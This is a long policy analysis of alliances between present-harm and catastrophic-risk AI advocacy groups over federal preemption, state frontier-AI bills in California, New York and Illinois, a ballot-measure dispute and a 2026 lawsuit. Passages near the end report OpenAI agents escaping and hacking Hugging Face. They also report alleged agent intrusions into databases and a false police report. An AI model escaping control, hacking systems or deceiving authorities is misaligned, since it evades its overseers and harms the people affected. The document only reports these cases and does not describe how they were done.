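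The catastrophic-risk groups also gave up, or at least risked, a chance at strong federal standards. They could have asked for those standards and stayed silent on state laws. Instead they insisted on a federal floor that states could exceed, which made a deal harder to reach because negotiators were offering the federal powers together with preemption. They acted partly out of self-interest, since they had state frontier AI laws of their own to defend. A bill that spared those laws and overrode only state laws on children or discrimination would better test their loyalty to present-harm groups, but nobody seems to have offered them that choice.

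The letter also left its signers free to change their minds. They asked senators to preserve state powers but did not promise to oppose a bill that failed to do so. They argued that Congress should not replace strong state laws with "weaker federal standards", so a group could later accept preemption by arguing that the proposed federal standards were stronger.

### Who stayed out, and what they did instead

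No union, AI ethics research institute, or organization devoted mainly to civil rights signed the letter, although the unions American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA had signed the March declaration. EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not sign the letter either, nor did PauseAI and ControlAI from the catastrophic-risk side. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual, but MIRI did not sign.

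An organization's absence from a letter is weak evidence that it disagreed, because it may not have heard about the letter in time or may have had a rule against signing it. Several of the absent groups clearly opposed preemption but worked against it separately from the signers. Unions had opposed the June draft in the House. EPIC was running its own campaign, and both it and the AI Now Institute had signed the "People's Action Plan".

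The letter's contents plausibly explain why some groups did not sign. Civil rights groups and unions would have had to endorse a minimum standard for federal law that did not address discrimination or jobs. Ethics researchers would also have had to accept the letter's sentence on existential risk. Consumer groups, which work on many issues, could treat the letter as one more campaign. This explanation fits McCammon and Van Dyke's finding that a threat alone does not overcome large differences in belief, but confirming it would require interviews with the groups that stayed out.

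Opponents of preemption could also appeal to union members by comparing it to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many workers blame for lost factory jobs. Perriello (2026) made this comparison in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*. Tom Perriello, who was running for Congress, had planned to leave AI out of his first months of campaigning, but voters raised it at every event in his first week. The trade agreement had also prompted coalitions. Sandy Fonda's environmentalists and Bill Towne's union in upstate New York campaigned together against it, and Van Dyke and Amos cite research in which it brought labor groups together across national borders. The agreement threatened these labor groups but also gave them a place to take their complaints. A preemption bill similarly gives scattered state campaigns one committee in Washington to lobby.

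### Anthropic's draft bill

The next proposal came from Anthropic, which has many allies among advocates on catastrophic AI risk. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

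Safety advocates refused the offer, mainly because they thought the bill was weaker than the leading one already before Congress. Under the offered bill, evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is hard to prove about a danger that has never happened, and regulators might not have time for a court case.

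Present-harm advocates have long suspected that groups funded by the AI industry will side with it in important disputes. People in the safety community publicly criticized an Anthropic bill, and the company backed down on part of it, which is some evidence against that suspicion. The evidence would be stronger if the critics had included organizations that depend on Anthropic's money, and if the bill had been good enough to tempt them to support it.

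### What happened to the antiwar movement after 2008

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Many opponents of preemption will see this as a victory, but the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan shows that an electoral victory can weaken a coalition.

Heaney and Rojas's *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011) draws on 5,398 surveys collected at antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009. The surveys covered 27 protests, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, and the researchers also interviewed 40 movement leaders, according to the University of Michigan's *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Between January 2009, when Barack Obama took office, and that November, the share of protesters who were Democrats fell from 37% to 19%, while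 the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16% to 34%.

Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan, which should have outraged the antiwar movement. But Democrats who disliked Republicans had been more likely to turn up to protests, and they had less reason to with a Democrat in the White House. Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* says Heaney and Rojas's later book argues that the movement shrank because Democrats had won power, even though the wars continued. Its largest and broadest coalition collapsed, and smaller, more radical ones replaced it.

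The departure of Democrats can't directly account for the whole decline. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Econlib (2011) quotes, the largest protest in the study drew over 100,000 people in January 2007, but by October 2009 protests were drawing only hundreds, and the Democrats' share had fallen from about 50% to roughly 20%. If a crowd of 100,000 had been half Democrats and only Democrats had left, 62,500 people would have remained when their share reached 20%. Since only hundreds were still attending, nearly all the non-Democrats must have stopped coming too.

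Comparing the largest protest with ordinary ones exaggerates the fall, but doesn't account for all of it. Heaney and Rojas argue that the movement lost its critical mass. Big protests need broad coalitions to organize them, and people who would join a crowd may skip a small gathering. Cortright's view that activists had moved into lobbying could also explain part of the fall. The worry for AI advocates is that losing one important partner could shrink a coalition by far more than that partner's own members.

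### What a Democratic Congress may do to the alliance

The closest parallel to 2027 is 2007 rather than 2009. Democrats took over Congress in January 2007 while George W. Bush remained president, and the largest protest in Heaney and Rojas's study was that month. Protesters did not stop turning out as soon as Democrats won Congress. Democratic participation dropped most clearly after the party won the White House, which Trump will still occupy in 2027.

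The opposition to preemption is also less partisan than the antiwar movement was. A Republican senator led the vote against the moratorium, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter. Support for preemption is bipartisan too, since three of the six sponsors of the Great American AI Act were Democrats. A Democratic majority may therefore not protect state laws. Trump can also block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in Congress, and he could demand preemption in exchange for signing one.

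A friendlier Congress may strain the alliance in a different way, by giving the allied groups more to disagree about. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Groups can fight a preemption clause together as long as they all oppose it, but to write a federal standard they have to agree on which harms it covers, which state laws to give up, and what to drop if they lack the votes. Unions and civil rights groups have long-standing ties to Democrats and may be able to get what they want without help from catastrophic-risk groups. Meyer notes that groups tend not to protest when they can reach their goals through ordinary politics.

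Access to power helped break up one conservative coalition. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion in 1973, Catholics, Mormons, Lutherans and other Christians rallied around a "right to life", and the National Right to Life Committee brought many of them together. Rohlinger and Quadagno found that the alliance frayed when its evangelical wing sought its own political power. Evangelicals began to frame issues around their own view of the state, other churches responded with theirs, and cooperation eventually became impossible. If one part of the AI alliance became the favored adviser of the new committee chairs, the others might likewise start to speak only for themselves, and the conservative members would probably be affected first.

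Van Dyke and Amos describe American lobbying coalitions as exceptionally volatile because they must keep adjusting to elections and policy changes. But a movement can stay mobilized after a win. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* recounts how *Roe v. Wade* gave the initiative to opponents of abortion, yet the abortion rights movement stayed mobilized for decades against determined opponents. AI companies that want one national rule will have more reason to press for it as states pass more laws. As long as they keep pressing, consumer groups and catastrophic-risk groups will have state laws to defend together.

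## Who joined the campaigns for state AI safety laws

Groups that want to pass a law, rather than just block one, need a text they can all at least tolerate. Four state bills show how far advocates on present harms and advocates on catastrophic risk have managed this: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; its successor, SB 53, which he signed in 2025; New York's RAISE Act; and Illinois's SB 315. All four deal mainly with catastrophic risk, so this section focuses on supporters other than catastrophic-risk advocates.

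The evidence on supporters comes from California, where legislative staff list the organizations that register a position on a bill. The New York and Illinois bills are useful mainly for comparing what legislators kept and what they cut.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The June version covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million of computing power to train. No such model was known to exist. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. From 2028, it would also have needed an outside auditor's certificate before release. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

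After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. SB 53 lets developers choose their own precautions, but a company with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar shift from liability toward transparency in the bills that followed SB 1047 in New York and Michigan.

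In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organizations that promote it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. This table draws on bill analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024, 2025) and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), along with groups' letters and news reports. It lists examples, and the sorting is approximate. An asterisk marks groups that appear in letters from September 2024 but not in the June analysis.

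| Type | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly catastrophic risk | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (co-sponsor), FAR.AI, Redwood Research | Secure AI Project (co-sponsor), Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research |
| Both concerns | Encode (co-sponsor) | Encode (co-sponsor) |
| Labor | SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA* | SEIU California, California Federation of Labor Unions, Iron Workers |
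| Children and families | ParentsTogether Action* | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action |
| Consumers, privacy and economic policy | Economic Security California Action (co-sponsor) | Economic Security California Action (co-sponsor), Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action |
| Civil rights and women's groups | Latino Community Foundation, National Organization for Women*, Fund Her* | Rights4Girls |
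| AI ethics research | None listed | Center for AI and Digital Policy is the closest |
| AI companies | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic warmed to it after amendments | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic supported it |
| Business groups against | California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet unless amended |

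The coalition for SB 53 looks much broader than the one for SB 1047. In June 2024, SB 1047 had 39 registered supporters. One was a union, none were child-safety groups, and most of the others were AI safety groups, startups and investors. By September 2025, SB 53 had 54 supporters, counting Encode's three entries as one, and about ten of them worked mainly on children or young people.

The difference is smaller than the dates suggest, because SB 1047 gained many supporters in its last weeks. The actors' union and two women's groups wrote to Newsom in September 2024, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). More than 120 actors and producers also wrote to him, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The sponsors eventually counted several more unions among the bill's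 supporters. Present-harm groups thus mostly joined the SB 1047 campaign late and the SB 53 campaign earlier. That fits the idea that working together builds trust, but SB 53 also required less of companies and was easier to support.

### Why present-harm groups backed these bills

SB 53 does little directly for children. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, much the same as in the federal draft of June 2026. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide would not meet that threshold. The child-safety groups were therefore supporting a law about catastrophic risk, which was other advocates' main concern.

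Parent, child-safety and youth groups gave a reason for joining that did not depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. In a letter to Newsom about SB 1047, ParentsTogether Action (2024) complained that parents were always "playing catch up" with threats such as social media. In a joint letter for SB 53, published by Encode AI (2025), child-safety and youth groups argued that legislators should act before AI harmed children as a decade of unregulated social media had.

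Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy, went further and co-sponsored both bills. In the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, presented SB 1047 as an answer to large technology companies that had put "profits over the public interest". A CalMatters hearing transcript shows that she and Adam Billen of Encode later testified together for SB 53. This cooperation was at the second level of the scale, and it relied on the concern that seemed most likely to suit both sides, the unaccountable power of a few companies. The parents' groups mostly stayed at the first level, sending letters that took little effort and didn't require them to give up anything of their own.

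### Who was missing

The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union do not appear on any of the California lists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy were willing to support SB 1047 only if it was amended. Oakland Privacy supported SB 53 from its early stages, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation does not appear among that bill's supporters.

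This pattern fits the earlier hypothesis that researchers find it harder than unions or parents' groups to ally with people whose theory they reject. But the reason may instead be that research institutes have no staff in Sacramento.

The lists also aren't fully reliable. The Senate's list, which staff verified on September 9, omits Anthropic, Design It For Us and ParentsTogether Action, all of which are on the Assembly committee's list from two days later. The committee's list omits the California Democratic Party, which is on the Senate's. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and even the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, are missing from both lists for SB 53, but given these gaps, their absence doesn't show that they had changed their minds.

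### Whistleblowers and a public computing cluster

Both California bills contained two provisions with appeal beyond people worried about catastrophic risk. One protected employees who report dangers. The other started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford to rent enough computing power from large companies.

CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, offered benefits to several kinds of supporters. SB 53 gives labor organizations three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan the cluster, and another three to people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The planners must also consider how the cluster could give priority to the state's existing public employees, many of whom belong to SEIU. The University of California, the cluster's preferred host, also supported the bill. The Signals Network, a group that helps whistleblowers,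 had an obvious interest in the bill's whistleblower protections.

In early 2025, SB 53 contained only these two provisions. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition, and the full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the rules on catastrophic risk that summer. The two original provisions had met little resistance, so legislators could have passed them alone and left catastrophic-risk groups with much less. Wiener kept everything in one bill, which gave supporters of each part a reason to defend the whole.

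It is harder to tell whether the provisions recruited anyone. Both bills had them, so they can't explain why one coalition was broader than the other. CalCompute is also a weak promise, because the planning depends on the legislature providing money and the law requires only a report by January 2027, not a working cluster. The benefit depends on later decisions, as does the cleaner air that California promised to neighborhoods near refineries.

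### What legislators removed, and whether anyone left

Wiener weakened both bills to reduce opposition. In August 2024 he dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He also adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions. Fortune (2024) reported that this made the company more supportive, but that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, both critics of the bill, still had lobbyists working on it.

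The cuts to SB 53 came mainly on September 5, 2025, a week before the Assembly voted:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the strictest rules rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

The last change removed protection from outside testers, who look for dangerous flaws in a company's models. Among employees, the law protects only those whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the result. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

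No supporter is on record as leaving because of these cuts. Even the Signals Network was still on the committee's list on September 11, though the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The child-safety groups' letter is better evidence of continued support because it is dated September 24, nearly three weeks after the amendments. Its signers included Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and Tech Oversight California. The evidence that unions stayed is weaker because it comes mainly from staff lists compiled within days of the change.

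Present-harm groups may have stayed partly because most of the cuts did not affect their concerns. A parents' group lost little when the audits were cut. The catastrophic-risk groups gave up more, but they got a law and a new ally in Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and its partners welcomed the amendments but refused to support the bill without further changes.

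New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, with protections for contractors as well as employees, a requirement that developers report incidents within 72 hours, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January 2027 keeps the 72-hour deadline but limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

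Independent audits were the main provision dropped from California's law, and its supporters accepted it without them. Illinois legislators required them within a year. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among such state bills on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. A weak first law may therefore have given other states something to build on, though Illinois might have required audits anyway.

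OpenAI also changed its position in response to events. It had opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026, after its agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Whether catastrophic-risk groups returned the favor

A lasting alliance would probably require each group to support the other's bills. AB 1064, a 2025 bill to restrict chatbots for children, is the obvious test of whether advocates on catastrophic risk would do so, because Common Sense Media co-sponsored it and supported SB 53 in the same session. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October, weeks after he signed SB 53.

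Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* describes a wide range of backers for AB 1064, including "tech safety groups" and religious organizations. "Tech safety groups" could include catastrophic-risk groups or only groups that campaign about social media. The phrase does not show that groups such as Redwood Research or the Future of Life Institute backed AB 1064, the way Common Sense Media backed SB 53.

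The clearest example of catastrophic-risk advocates helping on present harms came in 2026, when Encode campaigned alongside child-safety groups over a ballot measure. But Encode works on both concerns, so its conduct is weak evidence of how groups that care mainly about extinction would act.

Bills on discrimination and workplace surveillance would be a harder test of whether catastrophic-risk groups return their partners' support, since many of these groups have no expertise in either subject. A researcher could check whether each supporter of SB 53 appears in the committee analyses of such bills from the same session. The researcher would also need to separate groups that only registered support from those that sent witnesses or paid lobbyists. Without that comparison, it would be unfair to conclude that catastrophic-risk groups took their partners' help and gave none back.

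### OpenAI's deal with Common Sense Media

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. After the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media planned rival ballot measures on children and chatbots. OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems.

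On January 9, 2026, the two announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would have required companies to estimate users' ages, given parents more control, banned advertising aimed at children and restricted simulated romance. James Steyer, the group's chief executive, defended the deal as strategy, saying he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted for them.

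Other child-safety advocates objected to how he had made it. They had been lobbying together with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1064, and Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without them. Two groups that had supported SB 53, Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, sent legislators a letter against the measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* sets out their case:

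- The measure would exempt AI companies from protections that California already had.
- It defined the harms it covered as "severe", which could leave out emotional distress.
- If voters approved it, legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change it.

These objections match the illustration in which a group refuses a narrow law because accepting it would mean losing existing protections. The two-thirds rule made accepting even riskier, because a mistake would be hard to correct as chatbots changed.

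OpenAI's funding of a coalition that promoted the measure added to the distrust. Some participants had not known about the funding, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which cites the San Francisco Standard. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling".

On February 12, Encode AI and Fairplay jointly welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure and promised to oppose any legislation that copied it (Fairplay, 2026). In March, a wider group that included EPIC was still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. By then, at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

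The dispute ended in the legislature. On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. This provision appears to address much of the complaint about "severe" harms.

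OpenAI negotiated over the bill and then supported it. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic also took part and won an exemption on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18. The critics of the January deal could argue that holding out led to the new law. Steyer could answer that the threat of a ballot measure had led OpenAI to negotiate. OpenAI had also changed its approach to state laws more generally, so neither side can claim all the credit.

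The deal caused more division among child-safety groups than between them and catastrophic-risk groups. The damage was not permanent, since in September 2026 Common Sense Media and Encode AI both signed the letter asking the Senate to preserve state powers. This fits the idea that groups have reason to repair a quarrel if they expect to need each other again.

### What four bills can show about causes

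A broad coalition does not guarantee a law. Unions, actors, parents and women's groups all asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. He also vetoed AB 1064, which had a wide range of supporters.

The success of SB 53 is much harder to explain. Its requirements were lighter than those of SB 1047, Newsom's experts had recommended much of it, Anthropic backed it, and child-safety groups joined the campaign earlier. Because all of these changed at once, comparing the two bills can't show which changes mattered. Newsom might have signed the same text even if AI safety groups had been its only supporters.

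The cases are not independent. Wiener wrote both California bills, two of the three sponsors were the same, and some groups that backed SB 53 had been recruited to the campaign for SB 1047. Legislators in New York and Illinois could learn from California's experience. Democrats controlled all three state governments, so the cases don't show whether the same groups could work together in a Republican state, where unions might have less influence and religious groups more.

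All four bills also reached a governor, so this sample excludes campaigns that failed earlier. CSIS's survey includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A list of who supported those bills, or declined to, would help show whether present-harm groups affect a bill's progress.

The California record shows that present-harm and catastrophic-risk groups can cooperate to pass a law as well as to block one, and that at least some of them will keep supporting a bill after legislators have weakened it.

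## Arguments for and against one broad movement

The state campaigns brought together organizations that kept their own names and causes. Some advocates want to go further and build a mass movement that treats lost jobs, unsafe chatbots, data centers and extinction as parts of one fight. A movement requires more of its supporters than a coalition does, because they share an identity as well as support for a bill. Critics among both present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates oppose the idea, for opposite reasons.

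### The case for breadth

In Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy and John Sherman make the case for one broad movement. McCoy leads coalition work with the political left at the advocacy group Humans First. Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction. He spent decades in television and video production and says he knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

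Supporters of one broad movement argue first that catastrophic-risk advocates are too few. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew a couple of hundred people at most, mostly white men. By then Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. McCoy argues that persuasion will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless catastrophic-risk advocates ally with groups that have power of their own.

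McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, because people fight hardest over what already affects them. He says these worries share one cause, a few unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. Transformer gives the example of an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a company is building a data center behind the local school. Each family member has a different reason to join, and Sherman wants to recruit people like them, using what he calls "side roads" to the subject of extinction risk.

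McCoy also thinks waiting is dangerous because Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and the organized groups that take part will shape it. If catastrophic-risk advocates stay out of politics, the law will leave out their concerns.

Message tests support the claim that warnings about jobs and children move people more than warnings about extinction do, but they don't show that someone who joins over a data center will later call a senator about frontier models. The nuclear test-ban campaign suggests that many won't, since parents who had feared fallout mostly lost interest once tests moved underground. An organizer could check by following people who sign up over one issue and counting how many act on another.

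### Whether a mass movement would drop catastrophic risk

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a popular movement even though he wants governments to take catastrophic risk seriously. He wrote *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Like McCoy, he starts from the premise that arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large protests, so organizers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and the environment.

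Leicht expects a broad movement to go wrong because movements have trouble changing their demands. Supporters rally around specific demands and may feel betrayed when leaders change them, but useful policy on frontier AI changes as the technology does. A movement built in 2023 to stop models at GPT-4's level would soon have had an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction that way, so leaders would struggle to justify a change of course. More popular causes would take over the movement, and politicians could satisfy it with laws that do little about catastrophe.

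He also worries that catastrophic-risk advocates could lose the public support and expert credibility they already have. He thinks the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had paid to organize that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have called it manufactured. He also fears that experts would share the blame whenever an activist exaggerated or behaved badly.

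McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". Transformer adds that extinction ranks so low among the public's concerns that it may not reach the agenda without other causes. This answers only part of the objection, because Leicht is defending experts' influence with legislators, which doesn't depend on how many voters worry about extinction.

Less than two months after Leicht's essay, catastrophic-risk advocates found a simpler demand than a computing threshold: a ban on superintelligence. Leicht had complained that the field had no goal as large as Britain's exit from the European Union, which united people with very different reasons for wanting it. The ban comes close to being such a goal. It may be poor policy, since lawmakers would have to define superintelligence, but it should last longer than a threshold because it would not go out of date with each new model.

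Events since then don't settle the matter. In the September 2026 letter to the Senate, consumer and child-safety groups endorsed a warning about existential risk, which is the opposite of what Leicht feared. But the signers were professional organizations, so the letter is better evidence for coalitions than for mass movements. Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism the same month, much as Leicht had warned, though they had reasons to do so that didn't depend on any movement.

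Researchers could test his prediction by checking whether bills backed by mass campaigns kept their provisions on catastrophic risk as often as bills with only expert support. They could also interview legislative staff before and after large protests to see whether the staff's trust in safety researchers fell.

Leicht instead proposes narrow organizations that each credibly speak for one group of people. His model is Encode, which combined its reputation as a voice for young people with work on laws against sexual images of children. He suggests similar groups for workers and for artists worried about copyright. He and McCoy disagree less than they seem to, because both want people with present concerns to press for rules on AI. But Leicht would keep their organizations separate and would not have AI safety donors fund a movement.

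### The objection to the "AI safety" banner

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) in response to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats both to humanity and to individuals and communities. Many people who work on present harms applauded. Chen accepted that the broad definition was clever politics but argued that they should resist the “AI safety” label.

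Chen argues that a label affects which solutions people consider. If the problem is called unsafe AI, the natural remedies are technical standards, audits and reporting requirements. These can make a system safer without changing what he sees as the source of the trouble: companies profit from AI because they can watch people constantly and because workers have lost power. Activists who have accepted the language of safety may be able to argue only about how well a company carries out its audits.

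Chen's precedent comes from *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this framing made violence by the police and prisons seem legitimate as long as officials followed proper procedures. Reformers turned to modernizing the police, and the new bureaucracy later helped fill the prisons.

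One historical case can't show that the word "safety" usually has this effect, and prisons grew for many other reasons. Chen also accepts that AI should be safe and that people who reduce bias and protect privacy are doing useful work. But recent laws fit his prediction fairly well. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. The September letter to the Senate also left out jobs and discrimination.

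Advocates of a broad movement can reply that it doesn't have to call itself "AI safety". McCoy blames concentrated wealth and power, which is closer to Chen's diagnosis than to that of an engineer who studies how to control models. The March 2026 declaration used the label "pro-human". But a new name wouldn't be enough if the movement's bills still required only audits and reports. Chen's objection would be much weaker if joint campaigns also won limits on workplace surveillance or stronger rights for unions.

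Leicht expects present harms to crowd out catastrophic risk, while Chen expects safety to crowd out economic power. The same law could disappoint both. Legislators could require audits too weak to stop a dangerous model and too narrow to help workers, and then tell both groups that the law had dealt with AI.

### Joint statements and what a signature costs

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The signers were varied, but they signed as individuals, so no union or consumer group had to explain the decision to its members.

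Organizations took that step in March 2026. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 42 of them, including the women's group UltraViolet, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Eight of the 20 organizations behind the September letter to the Senate are also listed. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI backed the declaration, the letter and the November lawsuit, which makes them the most consistent partners across the two groups.

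Members of the public can sign the declaration by entering their name, email address and country on *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, a page by the campaign group Ekō. The page blames Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and mentions addicted children, energy bills and the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Nobody can tell which of these concerns led a particular person to sign. An organization that signs risks more, since its members or donors may object, but it still commits no staff or money.

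Signing a statement takes little effort, so signatures are weak evidence of commitment. The superintelligence statement drew more than 100,000 names in a few months, whereas the protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because people all over the world can sign a statement and few can get to San Francisco on a Saturday. Still, legislators know how easy it is to sign, and will give more weight to groups that send people to hearings or vote out incumbents.

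### The lawsuit against five AI companies

A joint lawsuit takes more commitment. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court.

The Alliance for Secure AI is the only plaintiff that works mainly on catastrophic risk. The Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and Public Citizen works on consumer protection and many other subjects. The first-named plaintiff, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, belongs to Irreplaceable, a new organization trying to build the kind of movement McCoy and Sherman want. Irreplaceable demands "a say, a stake and a slowdown": public control over how companies use AI, an economy that works for everyone, and no AI systems that could threaten human existence. Its team includes veterans of the climate movement and civil rights organizations, according to *Irreplaceable*,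 a page on the nonprofit job board Idealist.

In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable says it wants to bring labor, consumer, child-safety and climate groups together in 2027 to agree on a federal agenda. It hopes for a law in 2029 and binding rules by January 1, 2030. That pace is realistic for building a movement but could be too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. The lawsuit, by contrast, seeks an immediate halt.

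Besides citing the July escape of OpenAI's agents, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners allege in their complaint that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. For the larger danger, they rely heavily on the companies' own statements, such as Anthropic telling investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

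The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
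- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its makers may be unable to contain

None of the five is specifically about children, jobs or discrimination. But the complaint presents catastrophic risk in terms that suit a consumer group, arguing that no other industry gets to treat unsafe products as inevitable. Public Citizen could make the same argument about a car or a drug, so it did not need a new theory of what is wrong.

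According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The order would leave today's chatbots on the market, including those that parents blame for harming their children. The Heat Initiative has therefore backed a remedy that mostly addresses its partner's concern. The lawsuit is fairly good evidence that some present-harm groups will work for catastrophic-risk advocates' goals, though it doesn't show that they gave up anything to do so.

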